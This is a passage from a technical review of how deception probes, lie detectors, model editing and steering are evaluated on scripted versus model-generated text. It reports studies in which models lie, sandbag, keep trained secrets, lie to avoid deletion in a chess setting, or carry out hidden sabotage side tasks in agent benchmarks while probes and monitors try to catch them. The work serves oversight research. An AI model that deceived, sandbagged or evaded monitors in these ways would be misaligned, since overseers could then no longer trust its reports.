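The recall figures also depend on a disputed threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce them only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the chat answers, whereas the published method scores each answer and takes the 99th percentile of those scores. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the probe's ranking of responses may be as good as reported. But if used as an alarm, the probe would probably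 miss more of the responses it is meant to catch than the reported recall implies.

### Training and testing on both kinds of text

Apollo's experiment shows that a probe can work on a model's own text after training on other text. It doesn't show how much better the probe would have done with on-policy training data. For that, a researcher needs two training sets and two test sets:

| | Test on scripted text | Test on the model's own text |
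|---|---|---|
| **Train on scripted text** | Performance on a typical benchmark | Performance a developer can expect in use |
| **Train on the model's own text** | Whether the signal learned from own text also appears in scripts | Performance with better-matched training data |

The most useful comparison is between the two cells in the right-hand column, because they share a test set. Suppose a probe trained on scripts has an AUROC of 0.98 on scripts and 0.80 on the model's own text, while a probe trained on the model's own text reaches only 0.82 there. Then nearly all of the 18-point drop comes from the harder test rather than the scripted training, and training on the model's own text would recover just 2 points.

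A small experiment tested "coup probes", which are meant to catch a model attempting to seize power, on a harmless stand-in for that behaviour. A system prompt told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. For the scripted version, the experimenter took ordinary answers to questions without the trigger and appended the same words by hand. The experimenter trained the probe on ordinary endings and these appended ones, then tested it on ordinary endings and "I HATE YOU" endings that the model had written itself.

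When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, it separated the test cases perfectly, even with no model-written bad endings in its training data. This is unsurprising, because it only had to detect the words "I HATE YOU". When the probe used only the first five tokens, adding scripted answers to the training data often made it worse. In one case, a probe trained on five bad and five ordinary answers by the model did better than one trained on 626 answers, of which five had bad endings written by the model and 308 had bad endings appended to them.

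The appended endings could not have helped the probe on the first five tokens, because a causal model's activations don't depend on later text. Those early activations are labeled "bad" but are identical to the ones from the ordinary answer. The model-written cases do differ early on, though perhaps only because their questions contained the trigger phrase. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about intentions, but it shows that a probe cannot learn anything from a script about the tokens before the scripted part.

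A second version was a harder test of content. A 14-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers when it saw the trigger, and the scripts contained wrong answers that the same model had written under a different prompt. The probe again needed no examples from the triggered condition when it used the whole answer and the final layer.

### False alarms when the training text doesn't match

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, has the full two-by-two design. It used a probe to decide which responses an expensive, reliable reviewer should check during training. The probe read one token at the end of each response, in the middle layer of a Llama model.

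The scripted responses came from people or leading commercial models. For the on-policy version, the researchers prompted the Llama model to write a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question, then kept the pairs that a judge model verified. They acknowledge that this text is not strictly on-policy, because they used special prompts and selected which pairs to keep. In the first section's terms, it is closer to the model's own text from another context.

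Probes trained on scripted responses and tested on the model's own text produced the most false positives. With the 8-billion-parameter model and a threshold set for high recall, such a probe flagged more than half of all truthful responses. With the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the model's own text and tested on scripts did nearly as badly. Probes trained and tested on the larger model's own text had a low false positive rate. For recall up to 90%, it was about the same as the rate for probes trained and tested on scripts.

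So whether the training and test responses came from the same source mattered more than who wrote them. Probes both trained and tested on scripts had the highest AUROC, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute to the commercial models' shorter, cleaner responses. This doesn't show that scripts are better training data for a probe in actual use, which is always applied to the model's own text.

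The mismatch did less harm to the models produced by training. At 70 billion parameters, the four combinations led to roughly the same rate of undetected deception, within noise. False alarms in this system mostly send honest answers to the expensive reviewer, so the mismatch mainly created extra work.

A change of subject and style can hurt a probe's performance as much as a change of author. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of the Llama model's honest test responses and 1.9% of the Qwen model's. A probe trained on MASK, a different collection of honest and dishonest answers, flagged 3.7% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen.

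False positives are also easier to measure than missed lies. A deployed model may lie too rarely for a developer to collect examples, but its honest answers are plentiful. The developer can set the threshold on those answers instead of on generic chat and know the false positive rate fairly well. Measuring how much recall remains at the new threshold still requires examples of lies.

### Whether on-policy lies make detectors generalise

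Liars' Bench, a test collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains lies that models were instructed to tell and lies by models trained to deceive. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors failed most often on types of lie that were new to them, especially those a reader can't identify from the transcript. One explanation is that the detectors were trained on off-policy lies and learned the wrong features.

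Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested that explanation in a project with Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models, using 12 settings that got models to lie in their own words. In the main procedure, they asked a question neutrally, recorded what the model seemed to believe, and asked again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie.

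The pressure took many forms. A model playing a family's publicist had to answer a question about a relative's conviction. A chess program had to choose between two moves after learning that it would be deleted if its rating rose above 1,200. In other settings, models agreed with a user's mistake. In still others, they picked a wrong answer because earlier examples had marked the right ones with a star, then gave an explanation that didn't mention the star.

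Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors, not linear probes. They trained the models to read a transcript and then answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Each training run used about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, drawn from half of the lie types. They then tested the detector on the lie types it had been trained on and on the rest.

| Lie types | AUROC |
|---|---|
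| In the training data, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| In the training data, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| New to the detector | 0.70–0.75 |

On new types, fine-tuning barely improved on asking the untrained model. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap, and most of the gain came in the first 400 examples. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with only a prompt. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

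Detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on responses in which a model falsely denied that it could draw pictures with text characters helped in the chess setting, where models also pretended to be less able than they were. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and training on other types of lie barely helped detect sandbagging. This suggests that the detectors learned features specific to each setting, such as a denial of ability, more than any general sign of lying.

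### What the labels can support

The labels are a serious problem for this experiment. A model's answer can change by chance when it is asked a question twice, and the first labelling scheme counted every random change towards a user's opinion as a lie. The researchers replaced those labels with labels from GPT-5, which had access to the full background of each case. About a quarter of the labels changed. For one kind of sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own, 46% changed. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on all ten sycophancy examples checked, but on only six of ten from the game settings.

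The detectors' high score on familiar types doesn't show that the labels are right. If a random share $e$ of balanced test labels is wrong, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only about $1-e$, so a score of 0.95 is compatible with up to about 5% random error. Systematic errors don't limit the score in this way. If every case of agreeing with the user is labeled "lie", a detector can learn to spot agreement and score almost perfectly.

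Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. A model may not have access to the reason for its answer, as when a star determined its choice and the model then made up a plausible explanation. Some apparent lies may be unplanned reflexes. Or the role may temporarily change what the model believes, so that a model playing a publicist doesn't contradict its current beliefs. In all three cases, some of the detector's examples lack the signal of deliberate lying that it is meant to learn.

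The result is good evidence that training on a model's own lies is not enough to make a detector work on new types of lie. It is much weaker evidence about how scripted and on-policy training compare, because the main experiment varied the type of lie without including a scripted version of the same lies. It also doesn't settle whether probes would do better, since fine-tuning changes the model and relies on what the model reports, while a probe does neither. Training a probe on on-policy data could remove the false alarms that FAR.AI found, but the probe could still fail on an unfamiliar type of lie.

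Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that the type of lie also matters. They trained 13 model organisms to keep a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest responses that it correctly passes, so chance is 0.5. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell to 0.52 on the model organisms. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold accounts for some of the loss.

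To test whether the special training caused the failure, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its system prompt instead. The Apollo probe was at chance there too. A follow-up probe, which read the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?", reached 0.85 on the prompted secret but had a median of 0.65 on the trained organisms. The Apollo probe thus seems to fail on this kind of secret whether it is prompted or trained in, while training a secret into the model lowers the follow-up probe's score.

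### The best case for scripted training

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a second FAR.AI study, gives the strongest evidence that probes trained on scripts can work in realistic conditions. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the model should know is false. Seven of the nine main models probed wrote none of this text, and the other two wrote 3% and 0.7% of it. Where the dataset included lies that some model had chosen to tell, the researchers added scripted text to the same group so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship.

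The probes were tested on coding agents' own transcripts. Each agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The strongest text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts.

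The probe's success may be due partly to where it read activations. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. In these tests, the probe read activations only on this scripted exchange, so the agent's own text affected the score only as context. About three-quarters of the training transcripts also ended with an added question and answer. This design reduces the mismatch between training and testing, but it means the result doesn't show that a probe reading the agent's own tokens would transfer as well.

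Two other details make the test easier than deployment. The researchers set the threshold for the 1% false positive rate using the test's own honest steps, which a developer couldn't do in advance for a new task. The secret instructions were also in the agent's context, where they could influence the activations, while the text monitors had no access to the system prompt. However, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting those instructions, because steps before the sabotage began counted as honest even in runs with the instructions.

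The same probes did well on some lies that a reader can't identify. They were tested on eight model organisms, including seven from Cooney and colleagues' study. For five of the eight, they separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. The worst result was 63%, for a model that secretly did badly at mathematics. It rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, and Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without one the model may not believe it has the goal. Across the eight models, comparing the model's probabilities for admitting and denying the goal worked about as well as the probe.

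These probes were trained on more data and more varied lies than Hopkins and colleagues' detectors. They were also applied to larger models and did not change the models' weights. Any of those differences could explain the better transfer. Nobody has trained the same probes on an equally large and varied set of each model's own lies, so it is unknown whether on-policy data would improve them further.

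### Words and situations that give the answer away

A probe can score well without detecting deception if the text reveals the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this by removing such text, for example a system prompt that requests the behaviour, or reasoning that mentions it. Across tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, the probes' AUROC dropped by 8 to 38 points.

The researchers also trained model organisms that never put the behaviour into words. Probes scored 0.58 on the biased models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. On the sandbagging models they scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. These results matter for scripted data because a script usually makes the misconduct obvious so that the label is certain. The clearer the label is to a human reader, the more likely a probe can score well from the wording alone.

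Other probes detect the model's situation rather than what it will do next. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether internal signals could warn of harm before a model writes anything harmful, and reported three failures.

- In a Qwen coding model, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. It never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe prefill.
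- In Llama 3.1 8B, probes at the last token of unsafe prefills identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When a probe trained on one subject and predicted behaviour in another, it gave no benefit in five of six combinations.
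- In Gemma 3 27B, directions for emotions made sense as descriptions of a blackmail scenario, but two versions of the scenario had indistinguishable activations until the first word that differed. Steering with unrelated directions, such as cats or the weather, also weakened the claim that the emotions had a specific effect.

The two blackmail versions match, as the replay argument predicts, because identical text produces identical activations. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the model hasn't yet sampled its next words at the end of a prefill, and the same prefix can lead to both safe and unsafe continuations. If every prefix had a 70% chance of an unsafe continuation, even a perfect reading of the activations couldn't predict which runs would be unsafe. A fairer target is the share of unsafe continuations across many samples from each prefix. Changing the target wouldn't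 fix the more worrying problem in Fomin and colleagues' result, which is that the probe fails on new subjects.

### A case where scripted training worked better

Researchers who train a model to be honest also choose between scripted text and the model's own, and scripted text can work better. Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which the assistant answers a question and then says truthfully whether its answer was wrong. In one version, the wrong answers were mistakes the model had made itself. In the other, they were options it had never chosen in ten attempts. Both versions used the same questions and wording.

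Training on the foreign mistakes (off-policy) generalised much better than training on the model's own (on-policy). In one test, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model to argue for it and conceal any error, and later asked whether it had been truthful. After off-policy training, the model confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 5 points after on-policy training. This test favours off-policy training, which also uses answers supplied by the researchers. But the advantage was even larger in a tutoring task where the model wrote its own side of the conversation while pursuing a hidden objective.

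The off-policy version also made more factual errors. On questions that the original model had answered correctly, it gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy version. Training on dialogues full of mistakes the model had not made itself seems to have taught it to make mistakes as well as admit them.

The cause of the weaker on-policy results is still unknown. One possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so confessing them doesn't teach it to admit a known falsehood. But Chaurasia and colleagues found that honesty transferred almost equally well from mistakes the model made about 13% of the time and from ones it made about 65% of the time. Their experiment covers one model and mostly a single random seed.

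## Testing whether edits and steering survive in sampled text

Editing and steering aim to change what a model writes, whereas a probe only reads its activations. Many tests of editing and steering, however, check a single token or score a reference answer that the model didn't have to generate. Some reported successes are much smaller when the model has to generate its own answer, though teacher forcing explains only part of the drop.

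### How researchers edit a model and score the result

Model editing changes a small part of a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without retraining the whole model. One family of methods finds the layers that most affect the answer and changes a weight matrix $W$ there by an amount $\Delta$. Liu and colleagues give a formula that covers many of these methods:

$$\min_\Delta\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{edits}}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other facts}}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

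Here $k_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the edited question, and $m_i$ is the output that would produce the new answer. The first sum makes the edit take effect, and the second keeps the matrix's output the same for other facts. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. ROME and MEMIT are well-known methods in this family. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and GRACE and WISE store the edits in added memory.

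Researchers usually test an edit by giving the model the relevant question, feeding in the new answer token by token, and reporting the share of those tokens that the model ranked first. As with "Illinois Institute of Technology" in the first section, a wrong first token lowers the score only a little. Suppose an edit should make a model name "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and each name is one token. If the edited model still ranks "Marie" first, it can get the other two names right once "Wilhelm" is fed in and score 67%, yet write "Marie Curie" when it generates freely.

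A teacher-forced score needs a baseline, because the unedited model might also have scored 67%. On ZsRE, a standard collection of factual questions, Llama 3 scored 38.1% on the target answers before Liu and colleagues edited it. ZsRE doesn't use invented facts, so the model had probably already learned some of these answers.

### The fall from 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of score with ordinary question answering. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Every edit started from the original model, so earlier edits could not interfere. In the realistic test, the prompt included task instructions, and the model wrote its own answer until it produced a full stop, a line break or an end marker. A second language model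 then judged the answer.

Editing methods had scored about 96% in earlier tests. In the realistic test, six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, ranging from 61.1% for FT-M to 1.2% for GRACE. The same methods averaged 96.8% on the new questions under the old scoring, so the questions do not explain the drop. Average success across three models also fell on older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, a collection of invented facts.

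The ranking of the methods also changed, so a developer who chose one by its teacher-forced score could easily have picked one of the worst. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE and WISE scored 98.3% and 99.8% under teacher forcing, slightly ahead of ROME at 95.5%. In the realistic test, ROME scored 58.5%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

### How much of the gap comes from teacher forcing

The two tests differ in the prompt, the source of the earlier tokens, the point where the answer ends and the grader. Yang and colleagues varied these settings separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Their results line up into a path from the old test to the realistic one, in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above:

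| Setting | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test: bare question, teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the answer end naturally | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

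Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points, or 18% of its total fall, and WISE's by 24.6 points, or 31% of its total fall. Letting the answer end naturally, instead of cutting it off at the length of the reference as the old test did, lowered the scores more, by 22.7 points for ROME and 37.4 for WISE. GRACE lost most of its score once the prompt included instructions, because its edits generalised poorly to a changed prompt.

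These shares depend on the order of the steps. Without task instructions, FT-M scored 100% under both teacher forcing and free generation when the test cut the answer at the reference length. When the answer could end naturally, the score fell to 20.2%. The instructions made mistakes within the answer more likely, but they helped the edited model stop.

Yang and colleagues give examples of text that the old test had cut off. One model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a member of India's upper house, then went on to discuss boxing at the Olympics. A third, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the right date and then contradicted it. The contradiction is a real failure, but many users would forgive a repeated name, so the size of this loss depends partly on how strictly the judge grades.

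Cutting the answer at the reference length is closely related to teacher forcing, since the right stopping point and the right earlier words both come from a reference answer that would not exist outside a test. Together, they account for 68–78% of the total fall for every method except GRACE. Using the reference answer during testing therefore explains most of the gap, but errors that teacher forcing prevents from spreading do not explain all of it.

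A model in use would also need more than one edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, teacher-forced scoring gave averages of 37–49% across the three models, and the realistic test gave 6.5–12.4%. The teacher-forced scores were low enough to reveal a serious problem, but they understated it.

### Damage to unrelated facts

An edit should leave other answers unchanged, a property called locality. Liu and colleagues tested whether teacher-forced scores can detect locality failures. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B Instruct and varied $\lambda$, the setting that protects other facts, by a factor of 10,000.

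On unrelated ZsRE questions, teacher-forced accuracy stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, slightly above the 38.5% measured before editing. Across the same settings, the share of questions on which the model kept its original first choice of token fell from 82.6% with the strongest protection to 29.4% with the weakest. By teacher-forced accuracy alone, even the most disruptive edits seemed harmless. The edits themselves may have caused the slight rise, because 2,000 short answers could push a model towards the brief style of the reference answers.

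The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Of ten methods tested on unrelated ZsRE questions, Adaedit had the highest teacher-forced accuracy, at 48.0%, but kept the original first token on only 13.8% of the questions. MEMIT's accuracy was lower, at 43.3%, but it kept the original first token on 46.0%. Liu and colleagues also ranked the ten methods on each of two datasets. The rank correlation between the datasets was 0.97 when methods were ranked by first-token agreement, 0.28 when ranked by exact match to the reference, and −0.09 when ranked by more lenient reference-based scores.

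First-token agreement still doesn't measure whether the answer survived. After an edit, a model may begin with "Mike" instead of "Illinois" and still name the right employer, or begin with "The" as before and name the wrong one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the rest of the answer. A more direct test would generate answers before and after the edit with the same random draws, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' test of the relocated Louvre, and judge whether the answers agree.

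### How steering acts on a growing text

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token the model generates. The vector affects each token directly, and it also affects later tokens indirectly because the model reads the text it has already generated. The total effect on a long answer can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect on one token.

A researcher can separate the two routes by crossing the opening of an answer with the vector. Suppose a vector pushes a model towards flattery, and the researcher measures how often its next sentence flatters the user (invented figures):

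| | Vector off for the next sentence | Vector on for the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening written without the vector** | 10% | 25% |
| **Opening written with the vector** | 20% | 45% |

A test on ordinary text would find an effect of 15 points, but a user of the steered model would see an effect of 35 points. The steered opening alone adds 10 points when the vector is off. To measure this condition correctly, the researcher must recompute the opening's activations without the vector, because the KV cache would otherwise preserve some of the vector's effect.

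In an extreme case of the indirect route, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The vector closed over half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained one. A vector at the last layer can do little except change how likely each token is, and this one mostly raised the chance that the answer would begin with "To". Supplying "To" as a prefix worked even better than steering under greedy decoding. Changing the first word improved what the model wrote afterwards, and a test on fixed answers would have missed that improvement.

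Other evidence suggests the effects of steering can grow as the text gets longer. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of several vectors had steered a text. Its accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. The activations also became more similar to the steering vector as the text went on. Paraphrased versions of the text showed the same trend more weakly, so the effect is probably partly in the wording and partly in the content.

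Models can also recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to push models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. A control showed that continuing from the last few on-topic words didn't fully explain the return. Disabling 26 SAE features linked to the behaviour reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same resistance could protect a model from tampering or undo steering that its developers want.

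A steering direction taken from fixed text can still work over long stretches of new text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built one from 35 points in a single piece of reasoning, each just before the model began to express doubt about its work. A second model described the activation at each point in words. Vitenko replaced the part of each description that predicted doubt with one that predicted the next step, and a third model converted both versions back into vectors. The steering direction was the average difference between the original and edited vectors.

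Adding this direction at paragraph breaks made Qwen3-1.7B write 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across model sizes. The smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. Vitenko counts doubts by looking for English words such as "Wait", so the count would miss any doubts expressed in Chinese.

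*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) argues that a fixed vector is unreliable in long medical reports because the model's own text becomes less like the text used to find the vector. Its method computes a new vector from the current activation at each step, so the correction can change with the text. But the method adds a small trained network that could itself generalise badly.

### From multiple choice to open-ended replies

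Much of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions. In contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, the researcher writes a question with options A and B and appends the letter for the desired behaviour, then the letter for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)$$

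The test often uses the same multiple-choice format and measures the probability of each answer letter. It is quick and easy to grade, but it covers only one token, and the answer options put both behaviours in the model's prompt.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of how multiple-choice tests of steering can mislead. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people change it, while a system prompt told it never to allow changes. When asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone, the steered model chose "Yes" from the options given. Without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

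This is one question with one randomly sampled reply in each format. Another of their examples shows why a single reply is weak evidence. They steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked when it wanted a new car. It wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, which meant waiting, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. The sampled reply made the steering seem to have failed, and another draw could have made it look successful.

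In a broader test, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts to measure how steering changed the probability of continuations showing the desired behaviour and of continuations showing its opposite. Steering selected attention heads raised the normalised log-probability of the least likely truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered that of the most likely false ones by the same amount. The corrigibility vector lowered the log-probability of the desired answers by only 0.01 and that of the opposing ones by 0.04.

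GPT-4 had written all these continuations, so this improved measure still uses teacher forcing on another model's text. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider it less serious because they compare probabilities before and after steering. The change in probability is useful for comparing two steering vectors, but it does not show what the steered model will write, because an answer can become several times more likely and still almost never occur.

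Im and Li (2025) found more encouraging results in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They compared four ways of computing a steering vector on seven behaviours, again with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. In open-ended tests, GPT-4 rated the model's own replies from 1 to 10. The two best methods in those tests, shown in the table, were the mean difference described above and a vector from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of activation.

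| Behaviour | Multiple choice, mean difference: desired answers when steering against → towards | Open-ended change in rating, mean difference | Open-ended change in rating, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 10% → 74% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 16% → 90% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 24% → 64% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusing requests | 20% → 90% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
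| Self-awareness | 12% → 80% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 18% → 64% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 28% → 62% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference had the best multiple-choice result on all seven behaviours. In open-ended replies, it was best on four and second to the classifier on three. Im and Li conclude that their findings carry over to open-ended replies, which is mostly true if we count the behaviours on which each method was best. However, the classifier changed ratings more on average, by 1.65 points compared with 1.09 for the mean difference, because of its large effect on corrigibility.

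The size of the effect carries over less well than the ranking. The model refused in 20% of multiple-choice questions when steered against refusal and 90% when steered towards it, but the ratings of its open-ended replies differed by only 0.4 points. Part of this difference comes from the set-up. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for the multiple-choice test but fixed it for the open-ended one. They also computed new vectors for the open-ended test, using full responses instead of answer letters. Their study therefore compares methods for making vectors and doesn't show whether a vector made from multiple-choice questions works in open-ended text.

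Later work shows that steering can succeed in open-ended generation, depending on the target. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested broad targets, such as sounding enthusiastic, and narrow ones, such as including the word "hooray". They tuned the steering strength on separate examples and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 4 for the desired concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low.

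On Gemma-2-9B, mean-difference vectors scored an average of 2.76 for the broadest targets and 0.07 for the narrowest. Vectors trained directly on preferred and dispreferred answers fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting the model to show the behaviour scored around 3 at every level of breadth. The steep fall for mean-difference vectors may partly be because adding the same vector at every token suits a trait that runs through the whole reply better than a word that should appear once. Writing an instruction for these narrow targets is also much easier than finding a vector.

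### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average results can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found such inputs for every behaviour tested, and in several of its 40 datasets almost half the inputs were of this kind. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs across 36 datasets, with a range of 3% to 50% between datasets.

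Both studies use questions with two possible answers and measure the difference between the model's scores for them, called logits, before it converts the scores to probabilities:

$$m=\text{logit}(\text{desired answer})-\text{logit}(\text{opposite answer})$$

If these are the only two options, the desired answer has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If steering lowers $m$ from 3 to 2, that probability falls from 95% to 88%. The input counts as steered the wrong way, but the model will still usually give the desired answer. So the finding that a third of inputs moved the wrong way doesn't mean that steering spoiled a third of the answers.

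The multiple-choice format also contributes to the problem. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better for some behaviours when the desired answer was a particular letter or word. Replies without lettered options wouldn't have the letter bias, but they can fail in ways a single letter can't show, such as starting as intended and then reversing. The one-third figure is a reason to check individual inputs, but it is a poor predictor of the failure rate in open-ended text.

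Braun and colleagues found that a steering vector, which averages the activation differences from individual training examples, was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same datasets, argues that many behaviours are too complex for a single direction to capture. A researcher could measure how closely the differences agree for any vector, without steering the model, and then check whether that agreement also predicts steering success in open-ended replies.

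*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes another predictor, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and checks whether the right answer already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. A trained probe identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that steering will work at the same layer.

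Billa's main tests all use single-token answers. In a small demonstration with longer text, steering a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from London towards Paris changed its continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Billa says the main next step is to test longer answers systematically.

### Patching and circuits beyond one token

Activation patching shows which parts of a model affect an answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the answer. Researchers use results like this to identify circuits, small groups of components that together perform a task.

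Nearly all such work explains a single token, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Many newer studies still do. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), for example, measures how patching changes the distribution over the next token. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models generate text in different languages, changes one vector at the last token of the prompt.

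A correct claim about one token can explain little of a longer answer. If a circuit picks the same token as the full model 95% of the time on correct text, and its disagreements are independent, it will reproduce only 36% of the model's 20-token answers exactly. The circuit may also omit components that matter only later in the answer, such as those that track what the model has already generated.

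*Circuit Stability* describes an alternative called joint-token patching, which compares the distributions over whole answers. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution, $P^{\text{do}}$ the patched model's, and $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the chain rule for this divergence,

$$D(P\,\Vert\,P^{\text{do}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\Vert\,P^{\text{do}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

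The prefixes $y_{<t}$ on the right come from the unpatched model. A researcher can therefore use teacher forcing to measure a patch's effect on whole answers, provided that the fixed texts are samples from the unpatched model and not reference answers. This measures how much the patch changes the distribution overall. The researcher has to let the patched model generate to see what it writes after it departs from the unpatched model.

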